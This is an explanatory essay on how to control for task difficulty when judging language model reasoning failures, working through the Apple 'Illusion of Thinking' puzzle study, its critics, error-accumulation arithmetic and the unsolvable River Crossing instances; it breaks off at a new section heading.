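# Controlling for Task Difficulty in Claims About What AI Models Cannot Do

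## Ways to measure how hard a task is

Researchers often use puzzles to test whether language models can reason or plan. Puzzles have exact rules, a short program can check any answer, and researchers can make a puzzle larger by adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi, blocks to a stack, or digits to a multiplication. Papers usually call this size N and treat a larger N as a harder task.

Many of those papers make the same argument. Accuracy is high at small N and falls as N grows, sometimes to near zero past a certain size (an accuracy collapse), and the researchers conclude that the models cannot reason or cannot plan. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that used four puzzles. Researchers still use the argument. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes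 Tower of Hanoi as "a clean axis" for measuring how long a model can keep track of a problem. But falling accuracy shows that a model lacks an ability only if raising N changes nothing else that could lower accuracy, and raising N nearly always changes something else that could.

### What changes when N grows

In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Going from 5 disks to 10 raises the solution length (the number of moves in the shortest solution) from 31 to 1,023 and the state space (all the configurations the puzzle can be in) from 243 to 59,049. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple study, estimates that a model spends about 10 tokens on each move, or roughly 300 tokens for 5 disks and 10,000 for 10. The number of legal moves at each step never exceeds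 three.

River Crossing changes differently as pairs are added. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may share a bank with whom. In the Apple version, the boat holds two people when there are three pairs and three people when there are five. There are 21 possible boatloads with three pairs and 175 with five, before the rules exclude any. So the branching factor, the average number of legal choices at each step, is likely to rise while the solution stays fairly short. The larger boat also changes the tightness of the constraints, which is the share of candidate answers that the rules exclude.

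Search depth and familiarity can also change with N. Search depth is how many steps ahead a solver must look to see that a choice is wrong. Familiarity can change because textbooks and websites contain many small worked examples and few large ones. When several factors change together, they confound one another, and a researcher cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which one caused it.

Factors that make a task hard can be difficult to separate in an experiment, even when researchers define them separately. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on four puzzles up to size N = 7 and tested them at N = 8 to 10. They treat the growth of the solution, the number of possible moves and the amount of text a model must check per move as separate properties. The best score on the larger instances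 was 81% on Blocks World, where a player restacks blocks, and no score exceeded 0.1% on the other three puzzles. The team attributes the Blocks World result to the puzzle's structure. However, their data set had 549 Blocks World instances up to N = 7 and only 42 for Tower of Hanoi, so the amount of training data differed along with the structure.

### A corridor and a ten-move puzzle

Solution length and the number of possible move sequences can rank two tasks in opposite orders. A hypothetical corridor of 1,000 steps, with exactly one legal move at each step, has only one possible sequence. A hypothetical puzzle that takes 10 moves, with 4 choices at each, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, only one of which reaches the goal.

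| | Corridor | Ten-move puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 1,000 | 10 |
| Choices per move | 1 | 4 |
| Possible sequences | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| State space | 1,001 | up to 1,398,101 |
| Text needed for the answer, at 10 tokens per move | 10,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Chance of writing the answer without a slip, at 99.9% per move | 37% | 99% |

The corridor is a hundred times harder by solution length, but trivial by any count of the decisions it requires. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* about questions that require several look-ups on the web. They argue that a ten-step chain with one option per step is easy, while a two-step question with an unlimited range of candidates may be hopeless. Their example of a long but easy chain is a question asking for the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a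 Nobel Prize.

Length does make a task harder to complete without error, though, as the last row of the table shows. If a model makes an error on each move with probability ε, it completes L moves without error with probability (1 − ε)^L, or about e^(−εL), a formula that Mannem and colleagues use to explain failures on long puzzles. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would still fail the corridor almost two times in three. That would be a real weakness in steady execution, but it would not show whether the model can search. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one, so a model that checks its own work would do better.

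The table leaves out search depth, which matters most for the short puzzle and can vary even when solution length and branching factor stay the same. If a wrong move hits a wall immediately, a solver needs at most 4 tries per move, or 40 in all. If a wrong move becomes apparent only after five steps, the solver may have to check 4^5 = 1,024 continuations before each move, or about 10,000 in all. If it becomes apparent only at the end, the solver may have to check all 4^10 sequences, or about a million.

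### What the simple measures leave out

The best evidence on how well these measures predict difficulty comes from people. *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2010) reports 785 hours of play by almost 300 people on 35 puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, and must move them through a small maze onto target squares. Every puzzle had four boxes and a maze of similar size, yet median solving times ranged from about a minute to nearly an hour. State space size had essentially no rank correlation with those times (−0.07), and solution length had a somewhat stronger one (0.47). The best predictor (0.82) was a measure of how easily a puzzle splits into two halves that a player can solve one after the other.

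Solution length sometimes predicts difficulty better than that. In a follow-up on three puzzles, *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2011) found a rank correlation between solution length and difficulty of 0.90 for Rush Hour, where the player slides cars around a grid, but only 0.21 for a puzzle about rewriting strings of symbols. They also drew two artificial state spaces with the same number of states, the same number of connections and the same distance from start to goal. Every path in one leads to the goal, while each wrong turn in the other makes the route much longer, a difference that counting states or moves can't detect. These results are for human solvers, and a language model might find different things hard.

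Two puzzles of the same length can also have the same average branching factor but different numbers of possible move sequences. Two moves with four choices each allow 16 sequences, while a move with seven choices followed by a forced one allows 7, and the average is four in both cases. The number of choices does vary within real puzzles. In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025), it falls steadily over the course of puzzles in which the player fits pieces into a shape. It can also be unclear which moves to count. Lawsen lists a branching factor of 1 for Tower of Hanoi, which makes sense only if one counts just the move that the well-known solution method picks, not every move the rules allow.

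Which measure looks important also depends on the range of tasks a researcher tests. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in small game worlds where gates and switches blocked the way. Across all 150 attempts, the length of the shortest route explained the largest share of the variation in progress, 17%. Among the 69 attempts on instances of 45 actions or fewer, length explained only about 1%, while the number of gates explained about 25%.

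A deeper problem can even take less work to solve. *CombEval* (2026) contains counting problems with adjustable nesting, size and number of constraints. In problems without constraints, deepening the nesting from one level to four made a conventional solver slightly faster. Adding objects or constraints made it exponentially slower. However, more constraints do not always mean more work. For many problems, the hard instances cluster around one critical level of constraint, and the best-known example is the satisfiability threshold.

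Familiarity is the hardest of these factors to measure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen 3 school-style arithmetic questions with one that has seen 10,000. The same next question, with the same number of steps, may take real step-by-step work from the first model and little more than pattern completion from the second.

### Worst-case complexity and single instances

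Computer scientists have a precise theory of difficulty, which both sides of this debate use, sometimes carelessly. Worst-case complexity describes how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest instances of a problem grows with their size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all instances of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most researchers suspect that none exists.

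Complexity classes describe infinite families of instances, so they don't measure how hard any particular instance is. The travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but with five cities there are only 12 possible trips, which are easy to compare by hand. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* that no single instance is hard in theory, because for any instance there is an algorithm that simply stores the answer and returns it.

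Some instances of a problem are harder to solve in practice than others, a property called instance hardness. It is only loosely related to size. Fravel and colleagues searched for difficult cases of the travelling salesperson problem and built 20-city instances that took a solver several times longer than a 229-city instance, the hardest they measured from a classic library. According to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), some or even most instances of an NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check) may be very easy in practice, and problems with efficient methods may be very difficult. Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, though a simple rule gives each one.

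A small instance of an NP-hard problem may take very little work to solve, so the problem's NP-hardness does not excuse a model that fails on one. Solving a few small instances also does not show that a model has overcome the hardness of the problem. Anyone who wants to say how hard the instances in a test were has to measure those instances.

### Search effort depends on the solver

The most direct way to measure a task's difficulty is to run a solver on it and count the solver's work. Search effort is the number of states a named solver examines, or the number of conflicts it meets (dead ends that force it to back up). These counts are better than running time for comparing results because they do not depend on the machine. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) rates a puzzle's difficulty by the number of states a solver expands before it finds a solution, based on the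 finding that state space size did not predict human difficulty.

Search effort and solution length are different measures, though researchers sometimes use them almost interchangeably. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) define the structural difficulty of a planning instance as the length of its shortest plan. In an appendix, they compare this length with the search effort of A*, a standard search algorithm, and acknowledge that the two are related but not equivalent.

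Instances of the same size can require very different amounts of search. Fravel and colleagues studied a scheduling problem with ten jobs and five machines. The hardest of 100,000 random instances took one solver 4.5 seconds, while the hardest instance they found by deliberate search took 238.6 seconds. Tests of language models often use random instances too, and two benchmarks with the same N may require very different amounts of work, depending on how their builders generated the instances.

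Difficulty measured with one solver depends on the choice of solver, because different instances may be hard for different solvers. When Fravel and colleagues searched for difficult cases for each of two scheduling programs separately, they found structurally different ones. They therefore run several solvers and count an instance as hard only if even the fastest takes a long time. The differences between people and programs are larger. Jarušek and Pelánek point to small Sokoban instances that a simple exhaustive search solves quickly but that take people hours, and to others that people could solve but the best programs of the time could not.

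One way to avoid choosing a solver is to measure difficulty with the language model itself. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines an instance's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest reasoning after which that model answers correctly. This is a sensible way to study wasted effort, but it cannot explain why a model fails, because the measure already depends on the model's own successes and failures.

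### Reasoning models and token budgets

The models in these tests write out part of their work. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long problem may need many tokens before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far. Any fixed limit on the number of steps therefore prevents a model from solving some instances.

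Researchers limit how much text a model may write. In the Apple study, this token budget was 64,000 tokens. At 10 tokens per move, that allows 6,400 moves, so the corridor fits easily. Writing out every branch of the ten-move puzzle would take about 14 million tokens, more than 200 times the budget. A model can solve that puzzle only by ruling out most branches early, without writing them down.

Models also differ in how much of their token budget they use, so the number of tokens a model writes is a poor measure of an instance's difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deduction with a limit of 82,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth, while Qwen3.5's output kept growing up to the greatest depth tested.

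### Two positions on what makes a task hard

Most of the disagreement over particular puzzles is between two views of difficulty. On the first, difficulty is the computation that an instance requires, and a fair test has to measure it. Lawsen takes this view when he objects that counting moves confuses mechanical execution with problem-solving. On this view, a researcher who finds that a model's performance collapses at some N should first check whether the search effort, or just the amount of writing, rose sharply at the same N.

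On the second view, difficulty for a model depends mostly on what it saw in training. Shojaee and colleagues take this position when comparing results across their four puzzles. They note that comparing how fast two puzzles grow means little at the small sizes where models fail. One model handled a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed an 11-move River Crossing instance, and they suspect that the web contains few River Crossing puzzles like that one.

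Measuring difficulty by the computation a task requires means choosing a solver, and no available solver works the way a language model does. The view that difficulty depends on training is hard to refute after the fact, because developers seldom publish their training data and any failure can be blamed on the model not having seen enough similar cases. The two views predict different results in a difficulty-matched comparison, where the required computation stays equal and only one other feature changes. Giving the same instance unfamiliar wording should leave accuracy about the same if difficulty depends on computation, but lower it if difficulty depends on training.

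## Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping: long solutions, few choices

Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping leave the player the fewest choices of the four puzzles in the Apple study. Their solutions get much longer as N grows, but the player never has more than three legal moves to choose from. This makes them useful for testing whether models fail because they can't find the next move or because they have to get so many moves right in a row.

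### The Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues published their study in June 2025 and revised it in November. They chose puzzles because they suspected that models had seen many standard mathematics questions during training. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though human contestants did better in 2025.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that answers more directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens, and kept only answers in the requested format. A simulator then played through each list of moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution did not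 have to be the shortest.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, and DeepSeek-R1 fell to near zero at 9. In Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about four checkers of each color, a puzzle that takes only 24 moves.

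Two other results surprised the team. The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size until about the point where accuracy collapsed and then fell, most sharply in o3-mini, although the models had plenty of token budget left. Accuracy also did not improve when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack reasoning abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

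Others drew stronger conclusions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that nobody would solve physics with "systems that can't play Tower of Hanoi on a tower of 8 discs".

### How much there is to decide

Tower of Hanoi has three legal moves in almost every position. The smallest disk is always on top of its peg and can go to either of the other two. The third move is between those two pegs, where only the smaller top disk can move onto the other. This move is missing only when all the disks are on one peg, which happens in three of the 3^N positions. The average branching factor is therefore slightly under 3, while Lawsen lists it as 1.

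A simple rule gives the right move each time, though. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Following this rule gives the shortest solution without any search. Even a program that did not know the rule could search all 6,561 positions of the 8-disk puzzle almost instantly.

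In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue checkers stand in a row with one empty cell between them, and the two colors have to swap sides. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell or jump into it over one checker of the other color. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. There are never more than two legal moves, because at most one checker on each side of the empty cell can move, either the nearest one by sliding or the one behind it by jumping.

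In Checker Jumping, unlike in Hanoi, a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. With four checkers a side, the row starts as RRRR_BBBB. If a red checker slides first, the row becomes RRR_RBBBB. If a second red checker then slides, only red checkers can move from then on, and after two more slides the row is stuck at _RRRRBBBB. A blue checker has to jump instead. There are only 630 ways to arrange eight checkers and a gap, so a program would need very little search, but a model without a rule still has to look ahead.

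Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying an algorithm did not help the models. For Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive solution, which the models very likely knew already. Critics said that repeating it would add nothing, so the researchers ran the same test on Checker Jumping, where the solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied there was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would do much the same trial and error as a model without it, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether models can follow a direct set of steps.

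*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) includes a direct method for Checker Jumping in its prompts, which is to make any legal move that does not produce one of three losing patterns of checkers. At least one such move is always available, so the player only has to look one move ahead.

### Output limits and a satirical reply

The best-known reply to the Apple study was Lawsen's comment, dated June 10, 2025. Lawsen ran the experiments and found an error in the River Crossing tests, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. According to a note in the comment, Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's policies forbid it.

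The comment spread widely, and Lawsen then disowned it. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen described it as "obvious satire" that readers could not tell apart from serious papers. According to The Decoder, Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argued that this vindicated the Apple team. But some of the comment's points were correct. For example, some of the River Crossing instances had no solution, and the Apple team later dropped them.

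The comment's argument about output length changed between versions. The Apple prompt asked models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model would therefore rewrite its growing list at every step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves, reaching about 5 × 4^N tokens for N disks. A limit of 64,000 tokens would allow only 6 or 7 disks, just below where the collapse occurred.

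Other readers pointed out that models instead write the list of moves once, at about 10 tokens per move. Eight disks then take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget, and 12 disks take about 41,000. The list first exceeds the 64,000-token budget at 13 disks. The corrected comment acknowledges that the collapse came well before any such limit.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus made the same point against the original argument, but granted that the answers to the largest puzzles were too long for some models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all Hanoi instances above 12 disks in their revision. They also replied that the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves that 10 disks require. Output limits may therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles in the original study, but they can't explain failure at 8 disks.

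### How small errors add up

An answer can fit within the token budget and still be long enough for small errors to ruin it. If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability p completes L moves with probability p^L. This is the same formula that gave the 1,000-step corridor a 37% chance. Lawsen's comment applies it to tokens, as p^T, but rejects the argument on the grounds that models can notice their limits and adapt.

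The Apple results allow a rough test of the formula. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts. If its error rate was constant over the 255 moves, its accuracy per move was 0.182^(1/255), or about 99.3%. The table shows the success rates expected at the same accuracy for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
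|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% (observed) |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse between 7 and 9 disks, even though the model in this calculation is equally accurate on every move of every puzzle. The predicted success rate of 3% for 9 disks also fits the reported result, since it implies an average of less than one success in 25 attempts.

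The estimate is rough because it rests on few attempts. Four successes in 22 attempts would give a rate of 18.2%, so three of R1's answers were probably not in the right format. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 39%, and the prediction for 7 disks would then range from 27% to 62%.

The position of the first error is a stricter test. At R1's estimated error rate, the first error in a failed attempt at 8 disks should come at about move 93 on average. Shojaee and colleagues report that it typically came much sooner, giving a figure of around move 40 in one passage of their paper and around move 50 in another. These figures cover several models, some of which may have been less accurate than R1, so the comparison isn't exact.

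No constant error rate fits all the results. If the first error comes at around move 45, the error rate is about 2.2% per move, and a model with that rate would solve the 5-disk puzzle only half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its first errors also came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, whereas a constant rate would put them at about the same move.

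So the error rate seems to rise when a model has to produce a longer solution in one go. Shojaee and colleagues see this as evidence that models apply the algorithm inconsistently. It could also be related to the drop in thinking tokens, since a model that works out fewer moves beforehand would probably make a mistake sooner. Either way, solution length explains much of the collapse but not the early errors.

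Shojaee and colleagues also considered whether random sampling causes the errors. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, but at temperature zero it always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero failed at 8 disks, one disk earlier than with normal sampling, so the team concluded that sampling is not the main cause.

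I think this rules out less than it seems to, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so 25 failures on one puzzle are little more evidence than one failure. With an 18% chance of success, a single attempt will most likely fail.

### Stopping before the end

After correcting the token estimate, Lawsen argued that models could write out the whole list but choose not to. The comment cites a replication, posted on Twitter, in which a model working on Tower of Hanoi wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. If so, the simulator counted a decision to shorten the answer as a reasoning failure.

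Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, reproduced some of the Apple results and reached a similar view. His post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) argues that the Apple team overclaimed, though no more than the average machine learning paper. Chan places the study in a 60-year line of papers that scale up a toy problem until neural networks fail and then infer a fundamental limit. He describes the fall in token use as a sign of good judgment, since writing out thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve the puzzle (quoted in The Decoder).

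This explanation is plausible for puzzles that take thousands of moves, but weaker for 8 disks, where the list is only about 2,550 tokens long. It also predicts that failed answers should be short lists of legal moves, whereas a model that loses track should make an illegal move partway through. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would show how often models stopped early.

When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all wrote a function that solves 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen could not afford enough trials for a reliable estimate. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on much smaller towers in the Apple study, so a model can produce the method and still fail to carry it out move by move. Producing the method may not show much, because the recursive solution is a standard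 programming exercise that appears many times in models' training data.

Shojaee and colleagues make that objection in their revision. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps, and compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Marcus had used the same comparison in *Seven replies*, where he also called success with code a win for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. To the objection that people also make mistakes on long puzzles, he replied that people built computers to avoid such mistakes. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but a model that gets 99.3% of moves right and fails at 8 disks is only shown to be unreliable over long sequences, which is a narrower finding than that it doesn't understand the puzzle.

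### Solving the puzzle in pieces

Another way to test the role of length is to split the solution across many prompts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the last answer reached. They ran 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks up.

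They also had two copies of the model take turns proposing moves. This did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits were not the only cause of the original failures, and that the models also have a weakness in reasoning. The first conclusion follows from their results, since each answer was short. The second is less certain, because splitting the solution doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so errors still add up across prompts. Starting from the middle of a solution may also add a difficulty, because the simple rule for Hanoi requires knowing whether the smallest disk moved last, which the current position does not directly show.

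In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues split the puzzle further and added error correction. They used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, for each of the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle. The prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

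The arithmetic shows why voting helps so much. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer then wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be effectively zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

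Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often several models got a single move wrong at different tower sizes, and the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. Similarly, in 2026 Pushkin and Abbé asked o4-mini for one move at a time and measured error rates of no more than 8% at any step, with up to 12 disks. Choosing the next Hanoi move is therefore about as easy with 20 disks as with 5, if the model has the strategy and an accurate record of the position. The rising error rate in the Apple study must come from giving all the moves in one answer, where the model has to keep track of the position itself.

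The prompt contained the strategy, and a program outside the model passed the position from one step to the next, so these experiments don't show that a model could discover the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they left out discovery on purpose to study execution alone, but they report that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one.

### Hard steps in Checker Jumping

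A small, constant error rate per move can't explain the results on Checker Jumping. A model with R1's estimated accuracy on Hanoi, 99.3% per move, would complete a 24-move solution 85% of the time, but the models in the Apple study collapsed at about that length.

Pushkin and Abbé's experiments offer a partial explanation. They gave models the direct rule for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting row. Models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. This happened with o4-mini from 12 checkers a side and with GPT-5.2 at 15. The hard steps differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the models than from the puzzle.

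Voting cannot fix a step like this. By the formula above, if a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of attempts at 11 checkers a side, 16% at 12 and none at 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the overlapping predictions. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of attempts at 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% at 17, which takes 323 moves.

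In most of the Checker Jumping errors, the models chose a correct move but then wrote the new row incorrectly, usually by leaving out or adding a checker in a long run of identical letters. In Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors came from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but did not test this. The Apple study asked only for the moves, so its models had to keep track of each row but did not have to write it out. Those models were also older and collapsed on much smaller puzzles, so copying errors may explain only part of the collapse.

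Because solution length does not predict accuracy across puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues say in their revision that they use complexity mainly to track how a model behaves within one puzzle. This restriction is sensible, but it narrows what the Hanoi results can show. A larger N in Hanoi mostly means a longer solution, so the results mainly measure how long a model can keep going without a mistake.

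Even within one puzzle, a larger N is not always harder. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 choose one Checker Jumping move at a time, with voting, it solved 20% of attempts at 13 checkers a side, all at 14, none at 15, 96% at 16 and none at 17.

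## River Crossing: unsolvable and tightly constrained puzzles

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups.

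*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the actors-and-agents puzzle to a collection from about 800 AD, in which three couples cross in a boat for two and no husband will leave his wife with other men. The husbands correspond to the agents and the wives to the actors. A later version has missionaries and cannibals, and requires only that cannibals never outnumber missionaries where both are present. Efimova shows that a solution to either version can be turned into a solution to the other.

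### Which puzzles have a solution

Two seats are enough for up to three pairs, three seats for up to five, and four seats for any number. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write this rule as a formula: a puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

The rule holds because, when there are agents on both banks, an actor separated from their own agent would be with someone else's agent, which is forbidden. So every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, and any crossing that keeps agents on both banks has to carry complete pairs. A boat with two or three seats can carry only one pair and has to bring a pair back, so the group makes no progress.

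With a small boat, the group therefore has to get through this stage almost at once. The best it can do is take k actors across first and then send their k agents over together, which leaves N − k pairs behind. One pair has to return with the boat, so the left bank now has N − k + 1 pairs. All the agents there must leave in a single trip, so N − k + 1 can't be more than k, which means N can't be more than 2k − 1.

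A fourth seat removes the problem, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair over. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, use this method to solve the puzzle in 2N − 3 crossings for any large N. Mannem and colleagues found the same limits by computer when they built their puzzle collection. They found no solutions for more than three pairs with two seats or more than five pairs with three seats. With four seats, they found solutions for every size up to their maximum of 10 pairs.

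### Scoring impossible puzzles

The first version of the Apple study used a three-seat boat even for puzzles with six or more pairs, which cannot be solved with a boat that size. The simulator accepted only a list of legal crossings that brought everyone to the other side, so accuracy on those puzzles had to be zero whatever the models wrote.

The prompt gave no hint that a puzzle might be impossible. The question was how the group should cross, and the answer had to be a complete list of moves, so a model that recognized a puzzle as unsolvable could not get credit for saying so. Lawsen, whose comment drew attention to the error, writes that models scored zero for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems. That could have happened, but the comment includes no example of it.

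People have made this mistake before. According to *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals* (2016), the Renaissance mathematician Tartaglia offered a solution for four couples with a two-seat boat, and Bachet later pointed out that none exists.

An impossible puzzle also produces the sudden drop in accuracy that researchers read as a sign of shallow reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* hypothesizes that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. With a three-seat boat, a perfect solver would go from 100% at five pairs to 0% at six, where the puzzle has no solution.

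In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied to critics that the models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. This reply is fair but limited. The impossible puzzles added many zeros to the graph, but accuracy had already collapsed at smaller sizes.

However, the revision leaves only two to five pairs, and the boat holds one more person for four and five pairs than for two and three. The shortest solutions for two, three, four and five pairs take 5, 11, 9 and 11 crossings. The revised paper still describes the growth as close to linear, even though the solution gets shorter from three pairs to four. Four sizes with two different boats can't show much about how accuracy changes with complexity.

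### Why three pairs were too many

Shojaee and colleagues add that the three-pair puzzle has a far smaller search space than Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which some of the same models could sometimes solve. Each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2^7 = 128 positions, but the safety rule excludes most of them. If the agents are all on one bank, the three actors can be anywhere, which allows 16 arrangements, 8 for each bank. If the agents are split between the banks, each actor has to be with their own agent, which allows 6 more. That makes 22 arrangements, or 44 positions counting the boat's side. The 8-disk puzzle has 6,561 positions, all of them legal.

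The claim is correct, and it rules out the size of the search as an explanation for the models' failures. A program that keeps track of the positions it has visited can search 44 positions almost instantly. Spahn and Zeilberger's program, which treats people of the same kind as interchangeable, found all four shortest solutions in 0.04 seconds. A reasoning model with 64,000 tokens has room to write out every safe position several times.

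But Hanoi has a well-known rule that makes searching unnecessary, so the comparison doesn't show that River Crossing should be easier. The three-pair River Crossing puzzle has no equally simple rule for a beginner to follow. Halfway through, a pair that has already crossed has to go back, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A solver that doesn't keep track of past positions can also spend a long time revisiting them. Spahn and Zeilberger calculated that only four of the 11,495 legal sequences of 11 crossings get everyone across.

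Counting positions also leaves out the work of checking whether a position is safe. A Hanoi player compares two disks, while a River Crossing player has to check every actor on both banks and in the boat. Mannem and colleagues give this as one reason their small models never solved River Crossing.

Shojaee and colleagues give an example of this kind of mistake. In a two-pair puzzle, a model rejected safe positions because it overlooked an agent who was still on the bank. It then accepted a crossing that left the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other side. Its final answer was wrong, even though the standard prompt includes a valid two-pair solution to show the answer format. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors were, but if they were common, the models were failing to apply the rule, and a small search space would not have helped them.

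The Apple team's other explanation, that the web contains few such puzzles, is hard to believe for three pairs. The classic puzzle has three couples and a two-seat boat, and researchers have used it to illustrate artificial intelligence methods since the 1960s. The models may not have recognized it in a story about actors and agents, but that would be a different problem from its being absent from their training data.

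### Why 100 pairs were easier than five

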